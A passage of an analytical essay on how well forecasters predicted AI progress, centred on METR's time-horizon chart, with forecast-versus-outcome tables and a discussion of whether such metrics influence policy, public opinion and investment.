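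Others compare the chart with real work, as Naam did with company data. Naam is right that agents are far less reliable inside companies than on benchmarks, but that gap is weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, implied a horizon 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. But *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in that scenario. Both can be true, because a forecast can be far off on one measure and close on many others.

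Slow economic effects are also weak evidence against the trend. Sky News noted in February that job statistics showed little sign of AI. Becker replied that these statistics lag by months, and much of the progress was only a few months old. The economy can also stay mostly unchanged for a while during rapid progress, as Todd predicted in 2025.

### Were people who followed the metrics less surprised?

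Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
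| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

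This ranking fits the idea that following the metrics helps, but experts differ from the public in many other ways. Experts also forecast progress in mathematics poorly. The 2054 estimate comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd, who followed FrontierMath closely, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated scores by more on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on Cybench, a hacking test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Knowing the current scores seems to help people forecast a year ahead, but less so for hacking, where a surprise could be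 most dangerous.

Even readers who trusted the time-horizon chart had to choose which trend to extend. In March 2025 the best horizon was just under an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 7 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months to about 32. METR's figure was higher than both, at about 40 hours, partly because its new tasks gave recent models longer horizons. The faster trend was much closer, but in early 2025 it was based on only about a year of data. Todd says his forecasts were too slow largely because he split the difference between the two trends.

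Cotra did something similar in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the estimate to only 24 hours in case the faster pace was real. That guess proved too low, and in March Cotra replaced it with one that now looks too high.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the chart closely, has also been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. On that view, the best horizon might have reached 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was just over 2 hours, and he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but not much more. The metric helped him correct his first error within months, but a year later he still underestimated how much Anthropic's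 research would speed up.

Todd's other mistake was to treat equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On the logistic curve that capability indices use, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much added ability as a rise from 10% to 18%. Someone who dismisses a rise from 2% to 4% on a new test will underestimate how high scores will be a year later.

Many forecasters are also too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer, and allowed ranges as wide as 0 to 100%. On a question about AI in programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half the people could be right, whatever happened.

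The *AI 2027* team is among the chart's heaviest users, but its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would let an AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. Kwa notes that changing the team's assumption about how much easier each doubling gets moves the arrival of such an AI from 2028 to 2050 in their model. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. It tracks the speed-up minus one, so if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, one doubling makes them twice as fast and a second makes them 3 times as fast. This measure is closer to what the team wants to predict, but it is harder to measure accurately because engineers often misjudge how much AI helps them.

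The metrics seem to have helped people notice their mistakes sooner. There is less evidence that the metrics prevented large errors, and nobody has compared similar forecasters with and without access to them.

### Evidence that metrics changed decisions

In the clearest cases, an organisation acted on a test result and explained why. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused some internal work with it, giving early results from its own tests as one of its reasons. AISI built harder network tests after models did too well on the old ones. Neither case involved a chart that the public was watching.

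Evidence that METR's chart has influenced governments is much thinner:

| Case | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The International AI Safety Report relies on the chart, which Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls a key reference for it | A document uses the metric, but no decision follows from that |
| METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) plans for its work to "feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking" | Intention |
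| California, New York, Illinois and the EU drew up rules for frontier developers | Timing |

The last row is the easiest to over-interpret. By January 2026, ten months after the chart first appeared, METR had published a guide to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. Legislators had many reasons to act besides the chart, including lobbying, lawsuits and their own experience of chatbots. Better evidence of influence would be a bill or official memo that cites a measured result as a reason, or a draft that changed soon after such a result was published.

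A number can also be part of a rule without changing what anyone does. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research refers to a doubling in the pace of progress, but when the estimate came close to that, the company and METR interpreted the same evidence differently.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether charts like METR's, or demonstrations of what AI can do, change the views of the public or of officials. Polls that find widespread concern about AI can't answer this if they ask only how worried people are, because the worry could come from a chart, a news story about job losses or a conversation with a chatbot.

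In a 2025 post, Todd called the chart perhaps the most important single piece of evidence that powerful AI might arrive soon. Becker told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension after he understood the trend. But these accounts come from people who work on AI or write about it, and people who were unmoved by the chart have little reason to say so.

Researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment in which they randomly assign people to see the chart, a written description of the same facts, or an unrelated page. They would then ask what a 12-hour horizon means, how fast people expect AI to improve and which policies they support, and repeat the questions a month later. Without the question about meaning, a chart that alarmed people by misleading them would look like a success.

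They could also change the chart's axis, which might leave a very different impression of the same data. METR usually uses a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. Todd's post redrew the chart on an ordinary scale, where steady doubling makes a curve that stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. A UK entrepreneur described that shape to Sky News as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything." If such a chart were 10 centimetres tall with 40 hours at the top, GPT-4's 4-minute horizon would be less than a fifth of a millimetre high and GPT-5's about 9 millimetres.

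### Whether the charts attract money

A chart that warns some readers may convince investors that AI is about to become enormously valuable. Publishing it could then bring in more money and intensify the competition that worries safety researchers. Thompson writes that METR's analysis is "load-bearing" for advocates who expect AI to take off soon.

The best-documented use of these numbers is by a developer, Anthropic, whose securities filing gave figures on how much of its code Claude writes and how much more code each engineer now contributes. The company evidently thought investors would want to know this. But the figures are Anthropic's own, and the filing doesn't show that anyone bought shares because of them.

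Other evidence is weaker. Sky News referred to markets "moving based on small changes in AI assessments" without naming a company, a date or a price. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Newsroom America mentions the two events together, but the sale was already planned, so the timing is only a coincidence.

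Developers and investors might have known about AI progress without public metrics. A developer tests its models before release and sees results that METR never will, so it learns little about its own progress from the public chart. Investors can watch revenue, which grew faster than superforecasters expected. This argument is convincing for the leading companies and their largest backers, but weaker for a pension fund or a small government with no inside access, which may trust a nonprofit's number more than a company's sales pitch. Developers can also use a public ranking to see how their rivals are doing, which they can't learn from their own tests.

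METR's revisions could help show whether investors react to the published number or to the models. Its new tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon in January 2026, and its correction in March lowered Opus 4.6's, although neither model had changed. If chipmakers' share prices, or the terms on which AI companies raised money, moved just after those revisions, the number was the likely cause. If they moved only when a new model came out, investors were probably reacting to the model. A lack of movement after the revisions would be weaker evidence, because few investors may have noticed them.

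Investors' private records would be more direct evidence. A memo might show that a fund decided to invest before seeing the chart and added it later to persuade its partners. Another might show that a fund rejected an AI company, then changed its mind after METR published a new result. Only the second memo would suggest that the chart brought in money that wouldn't have come otherwise.
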